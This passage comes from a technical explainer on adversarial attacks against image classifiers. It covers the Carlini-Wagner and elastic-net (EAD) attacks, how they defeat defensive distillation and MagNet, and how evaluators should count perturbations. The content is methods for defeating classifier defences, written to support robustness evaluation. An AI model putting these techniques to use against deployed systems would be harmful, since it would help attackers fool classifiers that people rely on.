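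| f₆: lead of the strongest other class over the target, in logits | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f₇: smooth version of f₆ | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The attack uses f₆, with κ added. The distance of 3.22 for f₂ looks better, but the averages include only successful attacks, and f₂ failed on more than half of the cases, presumably the harder ones. Among the four losses that always succeeded, f₆ gave the smallest distances and cross-entropy the largest. (The distances are useful only for comparison within the table, since the final MNIST experiments gave smaller ones.)

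The losses that failed, f₂ to f₄, all use probabilities directly. Carlini and Wagner explain the failure by following a straight line from an original image to an adversarial example. Along this line, the target's logit rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the original image and steep close to the boundary. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger.

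No single c works both at the start of the attack and near the boundary. The c needed to get the attack moving is enormous, and near the boundary it is far too large, so the attack ignores the size of the perturbation. With f₄, the average c was about a million. A logit, by contrast, changes at a similar rate along the whole line, so one value of c can balance loss and perturbation size throughout.

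Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it fits less well. When the target's probability is tiny, its negative logarithm nearly equals the target's deficit in logits, so the gradient is about as large as that of f₆. Apart from a constant, f₇ is also the cross-entropy of a classifier with only the two leading classes, and it came within 3 percent of f₆. The printed formulas add to the uncertainty, because minimising f₁ as written would make the target less likely, and f₅ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using probabilities directly, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

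### Results on ordinary networks

The main comparison for the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack in 2016 was with DeepFool, an earlier untargeted l2 attack. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of this linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It stops at the first adversarial example and does not search for a closer one.

Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with small networks that had clean accuracies of 99.5 and 80 percent. They also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3, a widely used network, classified correctly. The average l2 distances were as follows:

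| Dataset | DeepFool | C&W, easiest target | C&W, random target | C&W, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

(On ImageNet, they looked for the easiest and hardest targets among 100 random classes instead of all 1,000.)

DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so it is fair to compare it with the Carlini-Wagner attack on the easiest target, where the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were 1.6 to 5 times smaller. They also took 10 to 100 times longer to compute than those of earlier l2 attacks. The figure of 0.17 for CIFAR-10 makes the attack look somewhat better than it is, because the network already misclassified about a fifth of the images, and these need no perturbation.

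Both attacks succeeded on every image, but Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful if the label changed, "no matter how much change was required". An attacker could achieve that by swapping in a different image, so the small distances, rather than the success rate, are the evidence that these networks were fragile.

### Defensive distillation

The softened probabilities in defensive distillation come from a modified softmax, which first divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence works as follows:

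1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities, which might be 80 percent "seven" and 20 percent "one" for an untidy handwritten 7.
3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, using an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, tried all nine wrong labels for each image, and stopped the attack once it had altered more than 112 input values. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10, so the well-known figure of 0.5 percent applies only to MNIST.

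A different attack seemed to confirm the result. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) found in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that at ε = 0.3 the attack succeeded on 88.03 percent of MNIST images against a network trained without distillation, but on fewer than 1.5 percent against one distilled at T = 100.

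Defensive distillation worked by making the gradients vanish. During training, the second network's logits are divided by a temperature T of 100, so it learns logits about 100 times larger to produce confident answers. When T is then set to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the absolute logits on MNIST and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. If one class's logit used to exceed another's by 2, it might now exceed it by 200, giving the weaker class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and often its gradient too, which leaves an attack that relies on this gradient with no direction in which to change the input.

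Papernot and colleagues had noticed that the distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as a sign that distillation made the network less sensitive to its input. But the gradient of a probability at one image doesn't show how far away the boundary is. Multiplying both logits in the two-pixel example by 100 makes the margin along the best direction 100 − 500s. The probability of the wrong class is now practically zero at the original image, yet the boundary is still at s = 0.2. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker but the adversarial examples remain.

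The rounding does not affect the logit loss, because this loss does not use probabilities. Larger logits only lower the value of c that the attack needs. In the scaled example, the threshold falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the attack succeeds at the first value of c it tries, with the same perturbation of size 0.2.

Older attacks could also work against defensive distillation once modified. In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner modified the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, mainly by dividing the logits by T before computing the probabilities. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4 percent of MNIST images at T = 100 and changed 36.4 pixels on average. L-BFGS also worked again once it used the logit loss.

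The fast gradient sign method, however, remained ineffective after the same division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Using logits is not enough either. A version of Papernot's attack used them and still failed because it gave equal importance to the logits of all classes, including those with no chance of becoming the predicted label. The loss f₆ avoids this by comparing the target class only with its strongest competitor.

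The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack needed these average distances for a random target:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. This is fair for MNIST, where they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and distance (a correlation of −0.05). On CIFAR-10 the distance nearly doubled, but this is still a very modest gain for a defence that seemed to stop about 95 percent of attacks.

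The two success rates, 0.5 percent before and 100 percent after, aren't directly comparable, because the old attack could alter at most 112 values and the new one had no limit. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack allows a better comparison, since it tries to change few pixels, as the old attack did. Even for the hardest target, it needed to change on average only 36 pixels on the distilled MNIST network and 29 on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. A colour pixel has three values, so 29 pixels are at most 87 values. Most of these attacks would probably have succeeded within the original limit.

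### Confidence and transfer

κ should be 0 when measuring distances, but higher values help with transfer, where an adversarial example for one network also fools another. This happens often, so if a defence makes gradients useless, an attacker can compute adversarial examples on an ordinary network and try them on the defended one. An example exactly at the first network's boundary may well fall on the correct side of the second network's boundary, which is in a slightly different place. A higher κ makes transfer more likely by moving the example deeper into the wrong class.

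Carlini and Wagner tested how κ affects transfer on MNIST, using two networks each trained on half of the data. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial examples that transferred grew steadily to nearly 100 percent. When the second network was distilled, κ had to reach 40 for a similar result. The transferred examples broke distillation a second time, without using any gradients from the distilled network.

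A lead of 40 is very large for an ordinary network whose absolute logits add up to about 5.8, so these perturbations were presumably much larger than those with κ = 0. The test shows that a defence fails to block transfer, but not that it fails within a small radius. The extra distance that a given κ requires also depends on the scale of the logits, so it can differ greatly between networks. In the two-pixel example, κ = 0.5 adds 0.1 to the distance, but with logits 100 times larger it adds only 0.001.

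### Three meanings of "C&W"

Papers use the name "C&W attack" for the l2 attack, for two related attacks from the same paper, and for a version of PGD. Of these, only the version of PGD is bounded.

The related attacks minimise the l0 and l∞ norms. Gradient descent can't minimise the l0 norm directly, because the number of altered pixels jumps from one whole number to the next. The l0 attack therefore starts by running the l2 attack on all pixels. It multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of the loss there to find the pixel that contributes least to the misclassification, then permanently restores that pixel to its original value. It repeats the l2 attack on the remaining pixels, restoring one more each time, until the l2 attack fails. On the ordinary MNIST network, it changed 16 pixels on average for a random target, compared with 45 for the better version of Papernot's attack.

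The l∞ norm causes a different problem because it depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change while another grows to take its place, and the two can alternate indefinitely. To avoid this, the l∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold τ by the amount of the excess. Whenever all changes are below τ, it lowers τ by 10 percent and repeats. This attack was less of an advance. On CIFAR-10 with a random target, its average distance was 0.013, against 0.014 for the iterative gradient sign method, a simple forerunner of PGD. Carlini and Wagner ran the older method at many radii to find the smallest that worked. For the easiest target, the older method was better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092.

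The version of PGD that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss replaces cross-entropy with the difference in logits but keeps PGD's fixed radius and projection onto the norm ball. It leaves out the rest of the Carlini-Wagner attack, including the perturbation size term, the constant c and the search for the smallest perturbation. The loss can still help because it targets the margin directly, whereas even maximizing cross-entropy exactly can miss a misclassified point in the ball.

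Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, use the loss in this way and refer to PGD "on the CW loss". With this loss, 100 steps and five restarts, they measured a robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network of 61.86 percent under PGD with the best fixed step size and 61.47 percent under Auto-PGD.

Other evaluations are less clear about which attack they ran. *AGFT* (2026), which presents a method for making vision-language models more robust, lists "C&W" beside PGD and AutoAttack, all with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The model's robust accuracy was 46.57 percent under PGD, 43.06 percent under C&W and 42.81 percent under AutoAttack. The paper cites Carlini and Wagner for the attack, but the shared budget suggests that it was PGD with their loss. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness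 of Vision Language Models* (2026) calls its attack at the same radius the "Carlini-Wagner (ℓ∞) margin attack", which readers could easily take to mean the 2016 l∞ attack.

Other papers still use the original attack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) runs the l2 attack with κ = 0 and describes it as unbounded. It plots accuracy against ε for two l∞ attacks but gives the average l2 distance for C&W. The form of the result can therefore help identify which attack a paper means. An average distance suggests one of the 2016 attacks. An accuracy at a stated radius may come from PGD with the C&W loss or from an unbounded attack whose results the evaluator compared with ε afterwards. Only the description of the method shows which was used.

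## How does the elastic-net attack find small l1 perturbations?

The elastic-net attack (EAD) keeps the Carlini-Wagner attack's loss and search over c, but adds the l1 norm to the measure of the perturbation's size. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack because researchers had hardly studied small l1 perturbations. Ordinary gradient descent handles the l1 norm poorly, so the attack also replaces Adam and the tanh substitution with a method that can return a pixel exactly to its original value.

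### Why l1 favours few pixels

Under the squared l2 norm, changing a pixel by a adds a² to the penalty. The first 0.01 of change adds only 0.0001, but going from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.0021. Minimizing this penalty therefore spreads the change across every pixel that influences the margin.

Moving a pixel another 0.01 away from its original value adds 0.01 to the l1 norm of the perturbation, however far the pixel has already moved. The smallest l1 perturbation therefore changes the pixel that lowers the margin most per unit until it reaches 0 or 1, and only then starts on the next. This is why the smallest l1 perturbation in the two-pixel example changes only the second pixel.

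On a linear classifier, the smallest l1 perturbation pushes a few influential pixels to their limits and leaves the others unchanged. A neural network's gradient changes as the pixels move, so its l1 perturbations are less extreme, but they are still concentrated in a few pixels. For this reason, the l1 norm is a common substitute for the l0 norm, which gradient descent can't minimise directly.

### The objective

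EAD solves

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to δ valid

where f is the Carlini-Wagner loss and β sets the weight of the l1 norm. With β = 0 the l1 term disappears and the Carlini-Wagner objective remains. Raising β makes the attack accept a larger l2 size in return for a smaller l1 size. The name comes from statistics, where the elastic net is a regression method that penalises coefficients with the same mixture of l1 and squared l2 terms, so that many of them become zero.

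The two-pixel example has an exact solution. Suppose the attack darkens the first pixel by a and the second by b. To reach the decision boundary it needs 3a + 4b = 1, and it should do so with the smallest possible value of β(a + b) + a² + b². At the minimum, lowering the margin a little further must cost the same through either pixel:

(β + 2a)/3 = (β + 2b)/4

Together the two equations give a = 0.12 − 0.08β and b = 0.16 + 0.06β, as long as a is not negative. The results are:

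| β | Perturbation | l1 size | l2 size | l∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.28 | 0.200 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | (−0.08, −0.19) | 0.27 | 0.206 | 0.19 |
| 1 | (−0.04, −0.22) | 0.26 | 0.224 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 or more | (0, −0.25) | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

At β = 1.5 the first pixel drops out and the attack has found the smallest l1 perturbation. A higher β changes nothing further.

The common value in the equation above is also the lowest c for which the attack succeeds. It is 0.08 at β = 0, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack, but 0.22 at β = 0.5 and 0.5 at β = 1.5. If c is very low, the elastic-net attack doesn't change the image at all. At the original image, the gradient of the loss term for the second pixel has magnitude 4c, and the l1 term opposes it with slope β, so at β = 0.5 the image changes only if c exceeds 0.125. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, even a tiny c produces a small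 change.

### One step of the attack

EAD starts from the original image and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of c · f + ‖δ‖₂², the objective without its l1 term, and take a step of size α against it.
2. Shrink every pixel's total change from the original image by β. If the change is β or less, restore the original value.
3. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Move a little further in the direction from the previous image to the new one, and compute the next gradient there.

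Suppose that after the gradient step three pixels differ from their original values by (0.004, 0.0005, −0.003), and that β = 0.001. Shrinkage turns these changes into (0.003, 0, −0.002), which reduces the l1 size from 0.0075 to 0.005 and returns the second pixel to its original value. Clipping matters only near the limits of the pixel range. If the first pixel started at 0.998, the gradient step takes it to 1.002, shrinkage brings it to 1.001 and clipping to 1, so its final change is 0.002.

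This shrinkage is the same soft-thresholding used to project onto an l1 ball, except that the threshold is fixed at β. Clipping after a projection can leave part of the l1 budget unused, but EAD has no such budget. Its step is a separate one-variable problem for each pixel, so shrinking and then clipping solves it exactly.

The fourth operation adds momentum. In step k, starting from k = 0, the attack extends the latest movement by k/(k + 3) of its length. This fraction is 0 in the first step, 0.25 in the second and close to 1 after a few hundred steps. If a pixel's change has just grown from 0.002 to 0.003 and the fraction is 0.4, the attack computes the next gradient with a change of 0.0034. This extrapolated image may have pixels outside the valid range, but the attack only returns a clipped image.

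*A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) introduced FISTA, the version with momentum, for tasks such as sharpening blurred photographs. Beck and Teboulle proved that after k iterations, its error is at most proportional to 1/k², compared with 1/k for ISTA, the same method without momentum. Both proofs require a convex objective, so they don't guarantee these rates when EAD attacks a neural network.

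### The true weight of the l1 term

EAD's published algorithm does not quite solve its stated objective, because it shrinks by the l1 weight β regardless of the step size α. For an l1 term with weight λ and a gradient step of size α, Beck and Teboulle derive a shrinkage of λα, and Tibshirani's lecture slides, *Proximal Gradient Descent (and Acceleration)*, give the same formula. The shrinkage scales with the step size because a small gradient step makes only a little progress on the rest of the objective, so the l1 term should also act only a little.

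To see the effect, consider a pixel whose change has settled at a nonzero value, with the pixel away from its limits. Let p be the strength with which the loss, less the pull of the squared l2 term, pushes that pixel away from its original value. In each iteration, the gradient step adds αp to the size of the change and the shrinkage removes β. Since the change stays constant, αp = β, so p = β/α. At a minimum of an objective with l1 weight λ, p equals λ. With a fixed step size, the algorithm therefore solves the elastic-net problem with an l1 weight of β/α instead of β.

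Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001 and an initial step size α of 0.01, which gives an l1 weight of 0.1, a hundred times the stated value. Their proof that the iteration solves the elastic-net problem omits the step size from the shrinkage, so it holds only when α = 1.

Torchattacks and Araujo's *ead.py* (2019), part of the AdverTorch library, both reproduce this behaviour. They multiply the gradient by the current step size and then shrink by plain β. The step size also falls in proportion to the square root of the share of steps remaining, so the weight rises. In a run of 1,000 steps with the settings above, the weight is 0.1 at the start, 0.14 halfway through, 0.32 after 900 steps and 3.2 at the last step. By then the shrinkage may pull the perturbation back across the decision boundary, but this does no harm because the attack has already stored its best successful image.

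This doesn't make EAD's adversarial examples less valid, but β is hard to interpret without the step size α and the number of steps. An evaluator who halves α to search more carefully, without changing β, also doubles the weight of the l1 term. Solving the two-pixel problem with a weight of 0.5 at α = 0.01 requires setting β to 0.005.

Torchattacks defaults to β = 0.001 and 100 steps for each value of c, while AdverTorch defaults to β = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, so its l1 weight starts at 1 and reaches 100. AdverTorch also returns to the original image for each new c, whereas Torchattacks continues from where the previous run ended. IBM's *EAD* repository, which holds the original code, includes a suggestion to save time by trying only one large value of c. Large values of c gave larger perturbations in the Carlini-Wagner attack, and probably do in the elastic-net attack too.

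### Why EAD drops the tanh substitution

The l1 norm has a kink at zero. The l1 term pulls a pixel back toward its original value with the same strength however small the change is, and the pull reverses direction once the pixel passes that value. Gradient descent therefore tends to jump back and forth across the original value without landing on it. Shrinkage avoids this by setting small changes to exactly zero. This step has a simple formula only when the optimiser works directly on the pixels, so it can't be combined with the tanh substitution, which has the optimiser work on w instead.

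Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by minimising the elastic-net objective in both ways on 1,000 images. The average l1 sizes for a random target, with the elastic-net selection rule described below, were:

| β | MNIST, tanh and Adam | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, tanh and Adam | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 | 13.62 | 13.39 |
| 0.00001 | 22.66 | 22.60 | 13.43 | 12.24 |
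| 0.0001 | 23.11 | 20.98 | 13.64 | 10.40 |
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 17.40 | 13.35 | 8.18 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 13.56 | 11.51 | 8.11 |

With β = 0 the two optimisers do about equally well. As β rises, the l1 size of EAD's perturbations falls steeply, while that of the tanh version's hardly changes on MNIST and changes only at the highest β on CIFAR-10. Switching the tanh version to other optimisers, including plain gradient descent, made no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tanh substitution can't handle the kink in the l1 term.

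Another possible explanation for much of the gap is the step size. The tanh version weights the l1 term by β, but EAD weights it by at least 100β. On MNIST, with an l2 size near 2 and an l1 size near 22, the squared l2 term is about 4 and the l1 term at β = 0.01 is only about 0.2, so the l1 term would have little effect even with a perfect optimiser. A fairer comparison is between the tanh version at β = 0.01 and EAD at β = 0.0001, where the l1 weight also starts at 0.01. EAD's advantage then shrinks from 39 to 6 percent on MNIST and from 30 to 10 percent on CIFAR-10, though it is still 22 percent for the easiest target on CIFAR-10. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the rise in EAD's l1 weight during the attack. Shrinkage is still the natural method for an l1 term, but a real test of the tanh version would have needed β values of 0.1 and 1.

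Shrinkage can also be too strong. When EAD selected the image with the smallest l1 perturbation on CIFAR-10, the average l1 size fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 but rose again to 6.57 at β = 0.05. With β = 0.05, each step moves every changed value back toward the original by 0.05, or about 13 of 255 levels, which is presumably too coarse for the search to settle on a small perturbation.

### Choosing the final image

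A run usually passes through many misclassified images, and EAD has two rules for choosing among them. The elastic-net rule picks the image with the smallest elastic-net score, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the l1 rule picks the one with the smallest l1 size, ‖δ‖₁. Suppose a run in the two-pixel example produced both (−0.12, −0.16) and (0, −0.25). At β = 0.5, their elastic-net scores are 0.18 and 0.1875, so the elastic-net rule would pick the first. Their l1 sizes are 0.28 and 0.25, so the l1 rule would pick the second.

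The elastic-net rule weights the l1 term by β, although the search used a weight of β/α. At β = 0.001, the rule therefore comes close to choosing the image with the smallest l2 size. On CIFAR-10, it chose images with an average l1 size of 8.18 and an average l2 size of 0.502. At these averages, the squared l2 term contributes about 0.252 to the score and the l1 term only 0.008. The l1 rule chose images with average l1 and l2 sizes of 6.07 and 0.613, which score worse under the weight of 0.001 but better under the search's initial weight of 0.1.

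The l1 rule is the right one for a test within an l1 ball, because the elastic-net rule may select an image outside the ball even when the search has found one inside it. AdverTorch's ElasticNetL1Attack applies the elastic-net rule by default, so the evaluator has to change the setting. The rule doesn't affect the search itself, so modified code could save the image each rule selects from a single run.

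### Results on undefended networks

The main experiment used the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Carlini and Wagner's work, with 1,000 correctly classified test images each, and Inception v3 with 100 ImageNet images. EAD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both tried nine values of c with 1,000 steps each, and κ was 0. Chen and colleagues fixed β at 0.001. They also ran iterative gradient attacks, relatives of PGD, at many radii to find the smallest that worked. For a random target on CIFAR-10, the average sizes were:

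| Attack | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner l2 | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| Iterative gradient, l1 version | 17.53 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| Iterative gradient, l∞ version | 33.30 | 0.680 | 0.018 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
| EAD, l1 rule | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |

With the l1 rule, EAD's perturbations had less than half the l1 size of the Carlini-Wagner ones, but their l2 size was 56 percent larger and their largest single change was almost four times as large. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, a perturbation with the Carlini-Wagner averages would fit inside only the l2 ball, and one with EAD's averages would fit inside only the l1 ball.

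The same trade-off appeared on the other datasets. The l1 size fell from 22.46 to 14.11 on MNIST and from 232.2 to 40.9 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the l2 size more than doubled and the largest change rose from 0.03 to 0.29.

These figures also show how concentrated the perturbations were. The squared ratio of l1 size to l2 size gives a rough count of the values changed, because it is exactly n when n values change by equal amounts and the rest stay the same. On CIFAR-10, it is about 1,200 of the 3,072 values for the Carlini-Wagner attack and about 100 for EAD with the l1 rule. On ImageNet, it falls from about 108,000 to about 650.

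Chen and colleagues also compare EAD with the l1 version of the iterative gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, EAD's l1 perturbations are 53 percent smaller, even with the elastic-net rule. But the l1 gradient attack was a weak baseline, because it used the l1 norm only to set the length of its steps and still moved every pixel in proportion to the gradient, as an l2 attack would. Its results were almost the same as the l2 version's, and the Carlini-Wagner attack found smaller l1 perturbations even though it doesn't minimize the l1 norm. EAD's gain over the Carlini-Wagner attack is therefore more informative.

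All the attacks in the table succeeded on every image. Chen and colleagues infer that the l2 and l∞ norms are insufficient for judging robustness, because EAD always succeeded even though its perturbations were large in both norms. The success rate can't support this inference, since none of the attacks had to stay within a fixed size. The l1 sizes are better evidence, because they show that we can't tell from a network's l2 distance how little total change is enough to fool it.

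EAD also broke defensive distillation at every temperature from 1 to 100, as expected, since it uses the same logit loss as the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Transfer and adversarial training

Chen and colleagues then computed adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on one distilled at T = 100. At κ = 0, few examples from any attack transferred. For random targets, EAD's transfer rate peaked at 98.6 percent, with the elastic-net rule and κ near 50, while the Carlini-Wagner attack's peaked at 87.4 percent, with κ = 40. The gap was much wider for the hardest target, where EAD reached 87 percent and the Carlini-Wagner attack reached 30.5 percent.

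Chen and colleagues attribute the elastic-net attack's better transfer to shrinkage, which removes weak changes and keeps the important ones. This is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, 87.4 percent may understate Carlini and Wagner's attack, since they had reported nearly complete transfer to a distilled network at κ = 40. At high κ the optimiser sometimes finds no suitable example even on the first network, and here it had only 1,000 steps for each c, a tenth of the default in Carlini's code. Second, the comparison uses each attack's best κ without accounting for the size of the perturbations, so it doesn't show which attack transfers better within a given ball.

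Another experiment tested whether EAD's examples are useful for adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Starting from 1,000 MNIST training images, each attack supplied 9,000 examples, one for every wrong label. The average sizes needed to fool the retrained networks were:

| Examples added | l2 size, Carlini-Wagner attack | l1 size, EAD with l1 rule |
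|---|---|---|
| None | 1.972 | 14.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.470 | 15.49 |
| EAD | 2.468 | 17.04 |
| Both | 2.513 | 16.83 |

Training on EAD's examples protected against l2 perturbations as well as training on the Carlini-Wagner examples did, and protected better against l1 perturbations. Combining the two sets had only a tiny benefit, though Chen and colleagues emphasise it. Training on both raised the l2 distance of the attacks' perturbations by less than 2 percent over either set alone, and the l1 distance was slightly lower than with EAD's examples only. Both attacks still succeeded on every image.

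### The MagNet test

MagNet is a defence built around an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A detector rejects images that the auto-encoder reconstructs badly or that the classifier treats differently after reconstruction. MagNet passes the remaining images to the classifier in reconstructed form, which should remove any small perturbation. It resisted Carlini-Wagner examples well when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner later broke it, but their attack relied on knowing that MagNet used an auto-encoder.

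Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested whether EAD could defeat MagNet without knowledge of the defense. They computed untargeted adversarial examples for 1,000 images per dataset on the unprotected classifier, using many values of κ, then sent them through MagNet. On MNIST, the best success rates were about 90 percent for EAD and 10 percent for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, they were about 80 and 52 percent. EAD did best at medium κ. MagNet's reconstruction removed the effect of examples with a low κ, and its detector caught those with a high κ.

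MagNet's apparent robustness on MNIST was thus specific to the attack. It is less clear whether the l1 norm was the reason, because EAD's perturbations were also much larger in l2 (2.80 against 1.48 on MNIST and 0.81 against 0.13 on CIFAR-10). The l1 sizes reported for MNIST can't resolve this, because several are impossible. They are below 0.5 where the l2 size is above 2.5, but a perturbation's l1 norm is never smaller than its l2 norm. Lu and colleagues also had to train MagNet themselves and could not reproduce its developers' strong results.

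Larger auto-encoders and two more detectors made MagNet more robust, but EAD's best success rate on MNIST was still 66 percent. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, added a different detector to the standard version of MagNet. At κ = 15 on MNIST, the detector raised the share of EAD examples that MagNet caught or classified correctly from 9.7 to 41.8 percent, but on CIFAR-10 it raised that share by at most about 3 percentage points.

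## Why are perturbations outside the allowed ball discarded?

The Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD often return a perturbation larger than the radius in the robustness claim being tested. Evaluators then discard it and count the attack as failed on that image.

### The counting rule

For a claim of robustness at radius ε, an attack on an image x with true label y succeeds only if its output x + δ meets three conditions:

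- The network misclassifies it, so C(x + δ) ≠ y.
- Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
- The perturbation satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the norm that the claim specifies.

In the earlier example of five images with l2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is 40 percent because the evaluator discards the last two perturbations. Without the size condition, all five images would count as errors and robust accuracy would be zero at every radius.

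*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) discards perturbations outside the allowed ball for attacks including the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack. Carlini and colleagues also accept this rule, as long as the evaluator states the threshold. If there is no threshold, they recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead of the success rate.

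### The argument for the rule

Only an error inside the ball contradicts a claim of robustness at radius ε. For example, an error at distance 0.7 is compatible with a claim of robustness at radius 0.5.

Carlini and colleagues turn this into a rule for anyone who attacks a published defence. If the developers claim robustness to l2 perturbations of size up to 1.5, an attack on that claim must produce adversarial examples within that limit. Finding adversarial examples with an l∞ size below 0.1 would be useful research, but it would not break the defence, because the developers never claimed robustness to such changes. (If one of these examples also had an l2 size below 1.5, it would count. The size of the perturbation matters, not the method that found it.)

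A robustness claim has a size limit because a large enough perturbation can change an image's true class. Carlini and colleagues note that l∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and that at least half of MNIST digits have an image with a different label within an l2 distance of 9. If an unbounded attack turned a 3 into an 8, the test would count the correct answer "eight" as an error.

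Without a limit, an attacker can also fool a network on every image by substituting another image that the network labels differently. This fails only if the network always gives the same answer. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, such a useless network would have a robust accuracy of 10 percent, while every useful network would have zero.

When perturbation size is unlimited, the success rate is mainly a check on the attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that it should reach 100 percent, and that a lower rate means the evaluator is applying the attack incorrectly.

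Discarding perturbations outside the ball lets developers choose a radius so small that hardly any attack succeeds, but this makes their robustness claim weaker, and readers can see that from the stated radius. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to justify the limits they choose.

### Shrinking a finished perturbation

An evaluator can shrink an oversized perturbation instead of discarding it. Dbouk and Shanbhag describe a "common workaround" for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is to project the final perturbation onto the l2 ball by multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖₂. Projection onto an l1, l2 or l∞ ball never moves a pixel further from its original value, so the pixels stay valid. The network must then classify the resulting image, because the attack succeeded with the larger perturbation.

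Shrinking a perturbation to fit inside the allowed ball often stops it from fooling the classifier. In the two-pixel example, the Carlini-Wagner attack returns (−0.12, −0.16), with an l2 size of 0.20. Projecting it onto a ball of radius 0.15 gives (−0.09, −0.12), where the margin is 0.25 and the classifier is correct again. This always happens when the attack has found the smallest adversarial perturbation, because a smaller ball contains no adversarial example.

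Shrinking a perturbation can help when the attack has made it larger than necessary. With κ = 0.5, the Carlini-Wagner attack returns (−0.18, −0.24), of size 0.30. Projecting this onto a ball of radius 0.25 gives (−0.15, −0.20), which still causes a misclassification and so counts as a success. Checking this takes only one more pass through the network.

Another option is to project the perturbation back into the ball after every step, which bounds the attack but may also weaken it. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried this on networks that place similar images close together and label a new image by its nearest neighbour. They tested two robustly trained networks on each of four datasets at an l2 radius of 4. Accuracy was 11 to 23 percentage points higher under the modified Carlini-Wagner attack than under PGD with only five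 steps.

Panum and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the attack and their choice of settings may have made it weaker than it could be. One possible reason is that the Carlini-Wagner objective still penalises the size of the perturbation, although the projection already limits it. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, so the results are an upper bound on robustness, although Panum and colleagues describe them as a lower bound.

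An evaluator who wants a bounded attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss can simply use that loss in PGD.

### Clipping compared with constrained search

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of what is lost by altering a finished perturbation. Its main question was whether l1 attacks depend on large changes to a few pixel values. The experiments kept the usual limit on the l1 size and added a cap on the change to any single value, from 64/255 down to 2/255.

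They used three attacks with 100 steps each:

- APGD-L1 is the l1 version of Auto-PGD.
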